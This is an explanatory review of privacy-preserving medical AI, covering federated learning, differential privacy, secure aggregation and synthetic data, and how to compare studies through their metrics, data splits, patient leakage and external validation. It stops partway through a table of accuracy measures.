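# Comparing results across privacy-preserving medical AI studies: datasets, metrics, validation and benchmarks

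## What privacy-preserving medical AI studies claim and how they are tested

Medical AI models learn from patient records such as scans, laboratory values and clinical notes. A model trained on data from one hospital's patients and scanners often works badly at another hospital, so developers want records from many hospitals. Privacy laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and HIPAA in the United States make it hard to gather those records in one place. A second problem is that neural networks can memorise some of the examples they learn from, and an attacker with access to the finished model may be able to work out that a particular person was among the patients. Privacy-preserving medical AI covers methods that deal with one or both of these problems.

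Researchers who test a privacy-preserving method report its utility, meaning how well the model or dataset serves its medical purpose, and its protection, meaning how hard the method makes it to learn something about a patient. They measure utility with a handful of familiar scores, but protection has no common score because the four families of methods (federated learning, differential privacy, secure computation and synthetic data) protect different things from different people.

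### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for mobile phones, which hold a great deal of private text and photographs. In medicine the participants, or *clients*, are usually hospitals. A model is at bottom a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means nudging those numbers until the predictions improve. One round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging, goes like this:

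1. A coordinating server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy for a while on its own records.
3. Each client sends its changed parameters, the *update*, back to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records. The average is the new model.

Suppose one parameter comes back as 0.2 from a hospital with 1,000 patients, 0.4 from one with 3,000 and 0.5 from one with 6,000. The new value, weighted by patient count, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, which is closer to the largest hospital's value than the plain average of 0.37. The server sends 0.44 to the hospitals to start the next round. It matters that they all start from the same values. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random numbers, but averaging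 two models with the same start produced a better model than either.

The protection is that patient records never leave the hospital, so no central copy exists for a thief to steal or a partner to reuse. A break-in at one hospital exposes only that hospital's patients.

The updates and the final model do leave, though. If a text model is simple enough, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Recovering images takes more work. In a *gradient inversion* attack, the attacker starts with a random picture, computes the update it would have caused, and keeps altering the picture until its update matches the real one. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) treats this as a threat to medical images and proposes a defence.

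Researchers disagree about how often the attack would succeed in a real project. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested it as a server operator who follows the rules but is curious about the data. They concluded that rebuilding images "appears improbable" with modern, performance-tuned models, even when an update comes from a single image. Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company. Their conclusion doesn't cover attackers who already know roughly what the images look like, which is a serious gap in medicine because one chest X-ray looks much like another. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) covers one such attacker, who has an image generator trained on public pictures and searches only among images it can produce.

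Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. Their project was not extended because Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the exchanged parameters might let one participant reconstruct another's private information. Valadi and colleagues, who recount the case, add that it involved tables of patient data, for which their own reassuring results on images may not hold.

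The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that either the model updates or the finished model are anonymous. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from RTAU, a British government unit for responsible technology, advises adding other techniques where updates might identify people. Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021) go further in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, arguing that nobody should call federated learning alone "privacy-preserving", because it controls where the data is stored but does not limit what others can infer from the results.

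### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes a daily count of its inpatients with HIV. The count rises from 12 on Monday to 13 on Tuesday, and a neighbour knows that the only change was Mr Berg's arrival. The neighbour now knows his diagnosis, although neither figure names anyone. If the hospital adds a random amount, typically a few units, to each figure before publishing it, a published 13 could easily have come from a true count of 12 or 15, so the neighbour can no longer be sure of Mr Berg's diagnosis. Differential privacy turns this idea into a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, define the limit, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

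In model training, the quantity that needs noise is the *gradient*, the list of small parameter changes that a training example calls for. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the usual method, DP-SGD, which repeats four steps many times over:

1. Draw a random group of training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Shrink every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
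4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, divide by the size of the group, and change the model accordingly.

Without the shrinking in step 3, one very unusual scan could change the model so much that no reasonable amount of noise would hide its effect. A separate calculation, the *privacy accountant*, gives the total privacy loss over all the steps as epsilon and delta.

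Differential privacy makes a stronger claim about the released model than any other family of methods. The claim holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has all the parameters and even controls the rest of the training data. Because it is a proof about the computation, it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. It does not hide the records from whoever runs the training, so in a federated project a lot depends on who adds the noise. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements, both called differentially private federated learning. If each hospital adds noise before sending its update, nobody else sees the update without noise. If the server adds noise after averaging, its operator may see every update without noise, and the hospitals have to trust that operator.

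Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy, and by more for some groups than others. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, notes that small groups in a dataset stand out more and may need more noise. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be greatest for underrepresented patients.

### Secure computation

Cryptography can let a server compute on numbers its operator cannot read. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) describe the two main tools in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers, so decryption happens only at the end. Schemes that handle only addition need far less computation than schemes for arbitrary calculations, and they suit federated averaging well. In *secure multiparty computation*, each participant splits its number into random pieces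 and distributes them, so that no single participant can reconstruct another's number. The result is exact, but participants must exchange a lot of data, and the amount grows with the number of participants.

*Secure aggregation* is multiparty computation for sums. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that hides each value with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. For example, hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 2, and they count from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts: 37 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 60 for B and C.

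- A sends 5 + 37 + 12 = 54.
- B sends 8 − 37 + 60 = 31.
- C sends 2 − 12 − 60 = −70, which on the circle is 30.

The server adds 54, 31 and 30 to get 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the true total. Each message by itself is a random number.

In the full protocol, participants also hold pieces of one another's secret numbers, so that if someone drops out, the others can help the server remove the masks left over in the sum. Each participant adds a second mask of its own, which keeps its value hidden even if the server reconstructs the first ones. If the server's operator is merely curious, the protocol is secure as long as unlocking a mask takes the help of more than half the participants. If the operator may also lie about who has dropped out, the threshold rises to two thirds.

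Encryption does not hide the result of a computation. If only A and B took part, and A contributed 5 to a total of 13, A could work out that B contributed 8. Likewise, a trained model leaks as much information after encrypted training as it would after ordinary training. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) calls the protection that encryption provides *input privacy*, meaning that the party doing the computing cannot obtain or derive anyone's input. Protection against working backwards from the result is *output privacy*, for which *Federated Computing* (2024), a survey of such systems, lists differential privacy as the standard tool.

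### Synthetic data

A hospital that wants to share data rather than a model can fit a generative model to its real records and release the artificial records it generates. For images, researchers have often used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates images, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and both improve. Ideally, the artificial patients resemble the real patients as a group without resembling any particular one.

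A generator can also memorise its training data. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving in Medical Image Analysis*, caution that synthetic images do not fully remove the risk of re-identification and may lack fine details of complex disease, which reduces their utility. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) states that synthetic data are at most as private as the process that generates them. It recommends training the generator with differential privacy and, before any release, running a *membership inference attack* to test whether someone can tell that a given patient's record was in the training data.

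Without differential privacy, the evidence that synthetic data protects privacy is that attacks on it have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's skill. Valadi and colleagues found an example of this problem in gradient inversion. The object detector YOLOv8-nano has a training mode that makes it vulnerable, yet an attack computed in ordinary single precision fails because the signal that guides it varies by only about one ten-billionth and is lost to rounding. An auditor who stopped there would have certified a system vulnerable to attack. The range of attacks tested also matters. In slides on when an AI model counts as anonymous, the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) lists membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction.

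### Why no single number measures privacy

| Family | What researchers can claim | Whom it stops | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The records never moved | Anyone who would have held or stolen a central copy | The updates and the final model |
| Differential privacy | A proven limit on one record's influence | Anyone who sees the released result | The records, to whoever runs the training |
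| Secure computation | Nobody else saw the inputs | The server's operator and the other participants, within stated assumptions | The result |
| Synthetic data | The released records are artificial, and the attacks tried on them failed | Attackers no better than the testers | Whatever a better attack would find |

According to *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025), each mechanism protects a specific target against a specific adversary. Epsilon measures only the limit in the second row. A model with an epsilon of 3 may come from a project that copied every record to one company's computers, while a federated model with no epsilon may come from hospitals that copied no records. Which is more private depends on whether the patient fears the company or the people who will later use the model.

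Running the same attack on every finished model and comparing the success rates is a sensible test for released models. It does not measure privacy overall, because it leaves out any protection that encryption gave during training. Encrypted and ordinary training can produce the same model, and the attack would then have the same success rate on both.

Many projects combine families of methods, for instance federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy. Each method adds a claim that a reader has to check separately.

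### Utility, AUC, Dice score and baseline

Utility is easier to define, but it also depends on the measure chosen. For example, a model might read 100 X-rays, 10 of which show pneumonia, and find 8 of the 10 cases while raising 9 false alarms. It would have found 80% of the cases and classified 89% of the X-rays correctly. A paper could report either figure as the model's utility.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased patient scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

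The *Dice score* measures how well a predicted outline on an image, such as the edge of a tumour, overlaps with a reference outline. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets, the score is 120/180, or 0.67.

A *baseline* is the model that a result is compared with. Suppose a federated model with differential privacy reaches an AUC of 0.85, a model trained without privacy protection on all the hospitals' pooled records reaches 0.90, and a model trained on one hospital's records alone reaches 0.80. The federated model's AUC is 0.05 below the pooled model's and 0.05 above the single-hospital model's, but an abstract may report only one of these comparisons.

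### When two results may be compared

Two published results are comparable when they differ only in the thing being compared, which is rare in practice. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) collects the work on brain tumours in one table. Its column of main results mixes Dice scores, accuracies and measures of image quality, from several editions of a public tumour collection and some private hospital data. One entry has no number, only the remark that federated training performed comparably to centralised training. The table is a fair guide to what researchers have tried, but it can't be used to rank the methods.

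A partial match allows a weaker comparison. If two studies use different X-ray collections but each reports its own baseline without privacy protection, a reader can compare the two losses, bearing in mind that noise may do less harm on an easy task. For a direct comparison, the following have to match:

- The data and the test patients. This covers the dataset, its version and its labels, and whether the clients are real hospitals or pieces of one divided dataset. The test patients may come from the same sources as the training data (*internal validation*), from a project hospital that took no part in training (*held-out-site validation*), or from an independent cohort, institution or country (*external validation*).
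- The accuracy measure, including how the researchers average it over diseases, patients or hospitals.
- The privacy guarantee: epsilon and delta, the accountant behind them, who adds the noise, and the *privacy unit*, which may be one image, one patient or one hospital.
- The attack tests: which attack, what the attacker knows beforehand, and what counts as success.
- For synthetic data, the real records behind the generator and the task that tests its output.
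- The baseline, along with the computing cost and the spread of results over repeated runs. A difference of 0.01 in AUC means little if the same training run, repeated with another random start, moves the score by 0.02.

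## Choosing the data, the hospitals and the test patients

Before training starts, a research team chooses a dataset, divides it among the clients, sets some patients aside for testing and decides whether to also test the model at a hospital that had no part in the training. These choices can change the reported accuracy by ten percentage points or more, which is often more than the privacy method reduces it.

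### The dataset and its version

Public datasets make comparison possible because two teams can download the same files. *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning* (Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, of which 18 used public data and 9 used private data, with 5 using both. Private data may be closer to everyday hospital cases, but nobody outside the project can rerun the experiment on it. Researchers in seven of the 25 studies did not state how many patients they had, so readers cannot judge whether a difference between two results is due to chance.

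*Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers that proposed new federated methods for healthcare. Twelve of the teams also tested their methods on popular non-medical datasets, ten of them on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. MNIST is fine for checking that an algorithm runs, but a score on digits doesn't show how well a method handles data from two brands of scanner. Only 10 of the 89 teams released their code and none released a trained model, so anyone who wants to try one of these methods on new data usually has to rebuild it.

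Two studies can also use the same dataset but include different patients. Of the 21 papers in that review that worked with health records or clinical tables, seven used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. Each team picks its own patients from such a database, for instance by age, diagnosis or length of stay. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the exact database query they used to select patients. Because all the records in MIMIC-III come from one hospital, a federated study that uses it can only simulate its clients.

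Datasets change between releases too. The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) is a yearly competition that supplies MRI scans with expert outlines of the tumours, and the federated studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed use at least four of its editions. Ullah and colleagues reached a Dice score of 0.89 on the 2018 edition, while Tuladhar and colleagues reached 0.674 on the 2020 edition. Federated training explains only about 0.01 of that gap, because Tuladhar's team scored 0.685 when they trained a model on pooled data. The other 0.2 comes from some mixture of differences in scans, networks and test patients, which a reader can't separate.

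Fiaz, Kanwal and Al-Said Ahmad (2025) reviewed 17 studies on mental health in *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, but decided against pooling the results statistically because the designs, datasets and test procedures differed too much.

### Dividing the data among clients

A team with one dataset and no partner hospitals can still study federated learning by splitting the dataset and treating each part as one hospital's data. How the team splits the data largely determines how hard the learning problem is.

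The simplest way to split a dataset among clients is to shuffle all the images and divide them evenly, so that every client has the same mix of diseases, scanners and patients, apart from chance differences. Machine learning papers call such clients IID, for *independent and identically distributed*. Federated averaging works well with them because each client's update is roughly what the pooled data would have given, with a little more random error.

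The team can also skew the pieces on purpose. A common method splits each disease's cases among the clients in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose alpha setting controls how unequal the shares are. With an alpha of 100, five clients would each get close to a fifth of the melanomas. With an alpha of 0.1, one client would typically get most of them and some of the others almost none.

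The amount of skew strongly affects results. Shi and colleagues report that Aggarwal and colleagues got 96.39% accuracy on brain MRI with data spread evenly across clients and 94.44% with uneven data. Ayekai and colleagues set a much harder test by skewing the classes in LC25000, a public collection of lung and colon tissue images. The lung part has three classes, so a model that gives the same answer for every image scores 33.3% on a balanced test set. Federated averaging and two refinements of it scored exactly 33.3%. Ayekai's own method, which groups similar clients and trains a separate model for each group, scored 100%.

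A reader needs to know which images each group's model was tested on before accepting a comparison of 100% with 33.3%. If a client's test images have the same class imbalance as its training images, a model can score very well by always predicting the client's most common class. A test on the full mix of classes would reveal this.

Dividing the data by real site keeps each image with the hospital it came from. Adnan and colleagues did this with lung cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American collection to which many hospitals contributed. *Federated learning for multi-center imaging diagnostics* (Linardos, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) made four clients out of centres in two public collections of heart MRI scans, and trained a model to recognise hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

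Site-based clients differ in several ways at once, including scanner, tissue staining, patient population, labelling habits and number of records. Artificial skew usually changes only the disease mix and leaves every client with images from the same machines. A method that handles an uneven disease mix may therefore still fail when the scanner changes. Two studies can both describe their clients as "non-IID" but test quite different conditions.

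Unequal dataset sizes alone can change which method performs best. When Linardos's team weighted every centre equally, instead of using the usual weighting by number of records, the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.768. If the data had been divided artificially so that every client had the same number of images, the two weightings would have been identical and the experiment could not have shown any difference.

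Researchers are also free to choose the number of clients. Saha and colleagues trained a lung cancer model on a public collection of chest CT images and reached 92% accuracy with two or three clients, 82% with four and 67% with six. But Ullah and colleagues, working on the 2018 brain tumour data, found that their Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.89 as the number of participating institutions went from 50 to 100. According to Shi and colleagues, the scans in that edition came from 13 institutions, so the 100 must have been pieces of a divided dataset. Such a result is some evidence of how the algorithm behaves as the number of pieces grows, but not of what 100 hospitals would gain from working together.

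For others to repeat an artificial division, the paper has to give the number of clients, the rule for dividing the data, alpha if there is one, and the random seed. A file that lists which image went to which client can replace these details.

How common is each kind of division? Shi and colleagues classified 68 federated studies of cancer imaging:

| Federated setting | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
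| Simulated, artificial division | 34 | 50.0% |
| Simulated, division by site | 32 | 47.1% |
| Training that ran across separate institutions | 6 | 8.8% |

The counts add up to 72 because some studies belong to more than one category.

*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 22 studies of heart disease in a similar way. Nine had real multi-site data, eight had mainly simulated clients and five were in between, with separate datasets or artificial sites standing in for hospitals. The share with real multi-site data, 41%, isn't directly comparable with the 8.8% in cancer imaging because the two reviews define "real" differently. Li and colleagues count a study as real multi-site if its clients are independent institutions or clinically distinct sites, while Shi and colleagues look at whether the training itself ran in a distributed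 environment. A study that treats each hospital in a national registry as a client but runs everything on one computer could therefore count as real in the heart review and as simulated in the cancer review.

Simulation has several advantages. It needs little more than computing time, and another team can rerun it exactly. The researcher can change one thing, such as the skew, and hold the rest constant. Because the researcher has all the data, they can also compare the federated model with one trained on the pooled records, which a real federation usually can't do. Real projects are also slower. In a distributed study of melanoma slides by Schoenpflug and colleagues, experiments took several days because the images were large and the hospitals' computers were unequal, and the team spent considerable effort configuring the network and logging the runs.

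Simulation leaves out mostly the things that slow real projects down. A simulated hospital never loses its connection or delays a round because its computer is old. It also doesn't record blood pressure under a different variable name from the other hospitals, because somebody has usually cleaned and harmonised a public dataset before the experiment. Tedeschini and colleagues trained a brain tumour model across five European institutions and found that training took 20% less time when the server did not wait for every hospital before updating the model. Only a study with unequal computers, real or carefully imitated, can produce a finding like that.

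Running a study on a real hospital network does not guarantee realistic data, though. Babendererde and colleagues ran their software at three German university hospitals and reached Dice scores of 0.764 on breast cancer slides and 0.754 on colorectal ones. The slides came from two existing research datasets, so the experiment is better evidence about the software and the network than about variety among the three hospitals' own patients.

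### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

A test is fair only if the model has never seen the test patients. This is easy to get wrong with medical images, because one patient usually supplies many of them. A CT scan has dozens or hundreds of slices, and a tissue slide is divided into many small tiles. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, most patients end up in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising a particular patient's anatomy or the colour of a particular slide. Researchers call this *leakage*, and they can prevent it by randomly assigning patients instead of images, so that all of a patient's images are in the same set.

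LC25000 is an extreme case, because its 25,000 images come from only 1,250 originals. It has 5,000 images in each of five classes: two kinds of lung cancer, healthy lung, colon cancer and healthy colon. Borkowski, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Lung and Colon Cancer Histopathological Image Dataset (LC25000)*, report that they photographed 750 pieces of lung tissue and 500 of colon tissue, 250 for each class. They then used software to rotate each picture by up to 25 degrees and flip it at random, making about 20 altered copies of each.

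Suppose a program sends each copy to training with probability 0.8 and to testing with probability 0.2. All 20 copies of an original end up in training with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, and the chance that all 20 end up in testing is negligible. About 99% of the originals therefore have copies in both sets, as Batchkala, Li and Rittscher (2025) calculate in *Evaluating Histopathology Foundation Models for Few-Shot Tissue Clustering*. For a single test image, an average of 15 of the other 19 copies are in the training set, and the chance that none are is 0.2¹⁹, or about 5 in 100 trillion.

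The copies are hard to regroup because Borkowski's team released them shuffled and numbered at random. Batchkala and colleagues regrouped them by using a pathology image model to sort each class into 250 clusters, which a person then checked and corrected. They also measured how much the leakage had raised test scores.

Their simplest classifier copies the label of the most similar training image. Using image features from ResNet18, a network trained on everyday photographs, it got 99.8% of the lung images right when the team split the dataset at random. When they kept all copies of an original image on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 91.7%, raising the error rate from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. On colon tissue, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.2%.

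Better models lost much less accuracy. With features from UNI, a large model built for tissue images, accuracy on lung tissue fell from 100% to 99.4%. So a score above 99% does not prove that a study had leakage, but it isn't much of an achievement if a strong off-the-shelf model can reach that score by looking up the nearest image.

Shi and colleagues collect federated results on LC25000. Agbley and colleagues report 99.99% accuracy on lung tissue and 99.72% on colon tissue. Liu and colleagues report 99.96% on lung tissue, compared with 100% for a model trained on the pooled images. Ayekai's 100% on skewed clients also comes from this dataset. Ordinary models would get similar scores on a random split, so we can't use these results to tell which federated method is better.

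The copies also weaken the claim that federated training matched pooled training. If the training set contains 16 copies of an original image and is split evenly at random among five clients, any given client has a 97% chance of holding at least one of those copies. The five simulated hospitals therefore have nearly all the same tissue samples, slightly rotated. Real hospitals have different patients, which is the main difficulty federated learning has to overcome.

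Researchers still use the dataset, with varying care. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (2026) reports an accuracy of 94.0% and lists the leakage among its limitations. A nearest-image lookup can score higher than that on a random split, which shows that readers can't correct for leakage by subtracting a fixed amount. *EffAtt-LungNet* (2026) made 3,500 further variants for each lung class and kept every variant on the same side of the split as its parent image. But the parent images were the released ones, which are themselves copies, so two versions of one original could still end up on opposite sides.

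Even the regrouped version of LC25000 can't be split by patient, because Borkowski and colleagues give the number of images but not the number of patients. Two original images may come from the same person.

IQ-OTH/NCCD is a widely used set of lung CT images from two Iraqi hospitals. Usharani and colleagues trained a federated model on it and report 99.40% accuracy. Shi and colleagues' review miscounts the dataset's patients, giving 1,097 (561 malignant, 120 benign and 416 normal). These are image slices, about ten for each patient. The dataset's own page, Alyasriy's *The IQ-OTH/NCCD lung cancer dataset* (2023), lists 110 cases, of which 40 were malignant, 15 benign and 55 normal. *Grad-CAM Enhanced Explainable Deep Learning for Multi-Class Lung Cancer Classification Using DE-SAMNet* gives the same three class counts as the review, but for images from 110 cases.

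The 99.40% accuracy also supports this. In a single test that counted patients, one error would give an accuracy of 99.1% at best (109 out of 110), so 99.40% would be impossible.

The number of patients matters for the split. *Lung Cancer Diagnosis From Computed Tomography Images Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2025) divided the 1,097 images 7:3 into training and test sets. If the split was random, a patient with ten slices had a 97% chance of appearing in both. Splitting by patient would prevent this overlap, but the test set would have only about 33 people, four or five of them with benign tumours. One misclassified patient would then change the accuracy by three percentage points, so half-point differences between methods are not meaningful on data this small.

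The sources also disagree on what the dataset contains. The dataset page lists 1,190 images in both the first version (October 2020) and the third (January 2023), but the studies use 1,097. The paper that used the 7:3 split lists 561 normal and 416 malignant images, while the other two counts have these numbers reversed. Anyone comparing sensitivity across these studies should first count the files in each folder.

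The size of the error from leakage depends on the measure as well as on the data. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a breast cancer study in which Zeng and Zhang made rotated copies of 60,000 cancerous tissue patches and only then split the data. They had also set aside 30 patients whose patches they did not copy. The F1 score, which combines the share of cancerous patches found with the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 86.4% on the leaky test set and 77.1% on the 30 independent patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on cancerous and healthy patches, fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%. Part of the fall in F1 probably came from a difference in how common cancer was in the two test sets rather than from memorisation. F1 depends on that proportion, and copying only the cancerous patches had raised it in the leaky test set.

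Some datasets cannot be split by patient. A public oral cancer collection has 1,224 images from 230 patients, more than five each on average, but no record of which image belongs to whom. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) reports that a patient-level split was impossible and uses a pixel search for duplicates instead. This search can find near-identical images but not different-looking images of the same tumour. Where patient identifiers exist, a paper should state the number of patients, as well as images, in the training and test sets.

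### Testing at another hospital

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, the two groups share the same scanners, doctors and referral habits. Internal validation therefore can't show how well a model works when these change, even with *cross-validation*, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. A held-out site is a harder test, though it usually shares the project's definitions and data preparation. In external validation, someone else may have collected and labelled the data. Li and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of test. *Cross-dataset validation* trains on some public datasets and tests on others, while *temporal validation* uses patients from a later period to show whether the model still works after equipment and practice change.

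Federated learning can appear worthwhile in one type of test and not in another. In a study described by Shi and colleagues, Roth and colleagues trained models to outline the prostate on MRI scans from four public datasets. On the internal test set, the federated model had an average Dice score of 0.889 and the locally trained models 0.881, a difference that hardly justifies setting up a federation. In tests across institutions, the federated model scored 0.875 and the local models 0.814, because the local models had learned their own hospital's scans and did worse elsewhere. The federated model may already have learned from the other institutions in such a test, so testing on a site left out of training altogether is stricter.

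Few teams make these stricter checks. Among the 68 cancer-imaging studies, 12 (17.6%) tested on an independent institution or dataset. Among the 22 heart studies, six reported held-out-site or external validation and one reported temporal validation. Li and colleagues also applied PROBAST, a standard checklist for studies of prediction models, and judged 18 of the 22 to be at high risk of bias, two at low risk and two unclear. The main reasons for the high ratings included incomplete reporting, few checks on whether the predicted risks matched the real ones, and the lack of external or temporal tests, so the ratings partly reflect the same shortage of testing as the validation counts.

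Federated learning does no worse than related fields on external validation. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, found external validation in 18.8% of 213 studies, which were not limited to federated ones. Still, federated researchers have less excuse for omitting it, because a team that has already divided its data by site can train on all sites but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each site without collecting new scans. Linardos's team did this with its four heart centres.

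When researchers do test elsewhere, the results vary widely. The table lists four federated models for which Shi and colleagues report both kinds of score.

| Task | Measure | Same sources as training | New institution or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules on ultrasound, five networks | Accuracy | 73.9–79.5% | 56–76% |
| Lung cancer type on tissue slides | Accuracy | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Outline of the prostate on MRI | Dice | 0.895 | 0.889 |
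| Melanoma on tissue slides | AUC | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The thyroid study is Lee and colleagues' *Federated Learning for Thyroid Ultrasound Image Analysis to Protect Personal Information* (2021). Six Korean hospitals contributed 8,457 images from four models of ultrasound machine, and a seventh institution supplied 100 images for the external test. The five networks classified between 56 and 76 of those 100 correctly. With so few images, even the best score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the ranking of the networks on this test is not very reliable.

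An internal accuracy of 74% is also less impressive than it sounds. Of the 8,457 images, 64% showed malignant nodules, so a model that called everything malignant would be right 64% of the time on a test set with that mix. The choice of patients probably made the task easier too, because it left out some of the uncertain cases that a clinic sees. Surgeons labelled a nodule from its needle biopsy if the result was malignant, suspected malignant or clearly benign. Nodules with an uncertain biopsy could be included only if the patient later had surgery.

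Lee's federated models and models trained on the pooled images scored less than five points apart on both the internal and the external test, so the drop in performance at the new hospital has little to do with federated learning.

The prostate and melanoma rows show that a fall is not inevitable. *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing* (Sarma and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on scans from 100 patients at each of three American institutions. The model did almost as well on a public dataset from elsewhere, and it beat every single-institution model on both tests. The melanoma study, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, involved six German university hospitals, one of which served as the external test. Its federated model scored lower than the pooled one on the internal test (0.86 against 0.90) and about the same on the external one (0.91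 against 0.90). An external score above the internal one usually means that the new hospital's cases were easier.

Heart sounds are a harder case. Qiu and colleagues used a public collection of six databases of recordings, treating four as hospitals for training and keeping the other two for validation and testing. According to Li and colleagues, the model classified 65.4% of the recordings correctly as normal or abnormal. It identified 59.2% of the abnormal recordings and 65.9% of the normal ones, where guessing would get 50% of each. The model did poorly on new databases, but without a matching internal score, the figures don't show how much its performance dropped. The team also gave every site a shared tenth of the data to start from. This raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.4%, but it means the researchers can no longer claim that no records moved.

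A second federated study by Qiu and colleagues reports 84.4% on the same six databases but has little else in common with the first. Its two participants held different information about the same recordings, an arrangement called *vertical* federated learning, and it used a different split.

The strongest external result in the heart review comes from Goto and colleagues, who looked for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound. Their data came from three American hospitals and one in Japan, and three sites took part in the training. At sites outside the training, the federated models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models trained at a single site. The team also simulated screening with an electrocardiogram followed by ultrasound, in a cohort where one person in 200 had the disease. The models detected 84% of cases, compared with 59% for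 human experts.

The gap between Goto's results and the 0.731 to 0.768 that Linardos's team got for the same disease doesn't show which method is better, because Linardos's team used MRI scans from small public collections, left out one centre at a time and had much more difficulty with the data. Goto's study does support the narrower conclusion that, for this disease and these tests, training at several hospitals gave a model that worked much better at new hospitals than training at one did. It doesn't show how much protecting privacy reduced performance, since the review compares the model with single-site models, not with one trained on pooled records.

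A model can also rank patients by risk as well at a new hospital as it did before, but get the risks wrong. Yordanov and colleagues predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure at 16 Dutch hospitals. Their federated model had an AUC of 0.67, close to the 0.68 of a model trained on pooled data. When the team tested it on hospitals left out of training, the match between predicted and observed deaths varied between hospitals. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. A doctor who tells a patient that the risk is 3% needs that number to be accurate.

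Only one of the 22 heart studies, by Heo and colleagues, tested its model on patients from a later period. The model was trained at two hospitals in Seoul to predict which emergency patients would need critical care or do badly. On the later patients, a model trained at one hospital had an AUC of 0.910 and the federated model 0.896, though which model did better varied with the hospital and the outcome. A hospital with plenty of its own patients may gain nothing from joining a federation if it only treats people like them. None of the 22 teams reported a complete plan for monitoring or updating its model once doctors were using it.

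## Choosing measures of diagnostic accuracy

Two studies may test on the same patients and still be hard to compare if one reports accuracy and the other an AUC. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of a review of 74 studies, lists 29 sets of results with and without differential privacy. Of these, 13 are accuracies, nine are AUCs, six each use a different measure, and one switches measure halfway through. The table below illustrates the seven best-known measures.

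| Measure | What it describes | Best value | Example: without privacy, then with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases classified correctly | 100% | Chest CT: 99.5%, then 97.4% (epsilon 8) |
| AUC | Chance that a diseased case scores above a healthy one | 100% | Health records: 80%, then 66% (epsilon 1) |
| F1 score | Balance between finding cases and avoiding false alarms | 100% | Clinical tables: 19.6%, then 19.8% (epsilon 1) |
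| Dice score | Overlap of two outlines | 100% | Abdominal CT: 94% (epsilon 0.5) |
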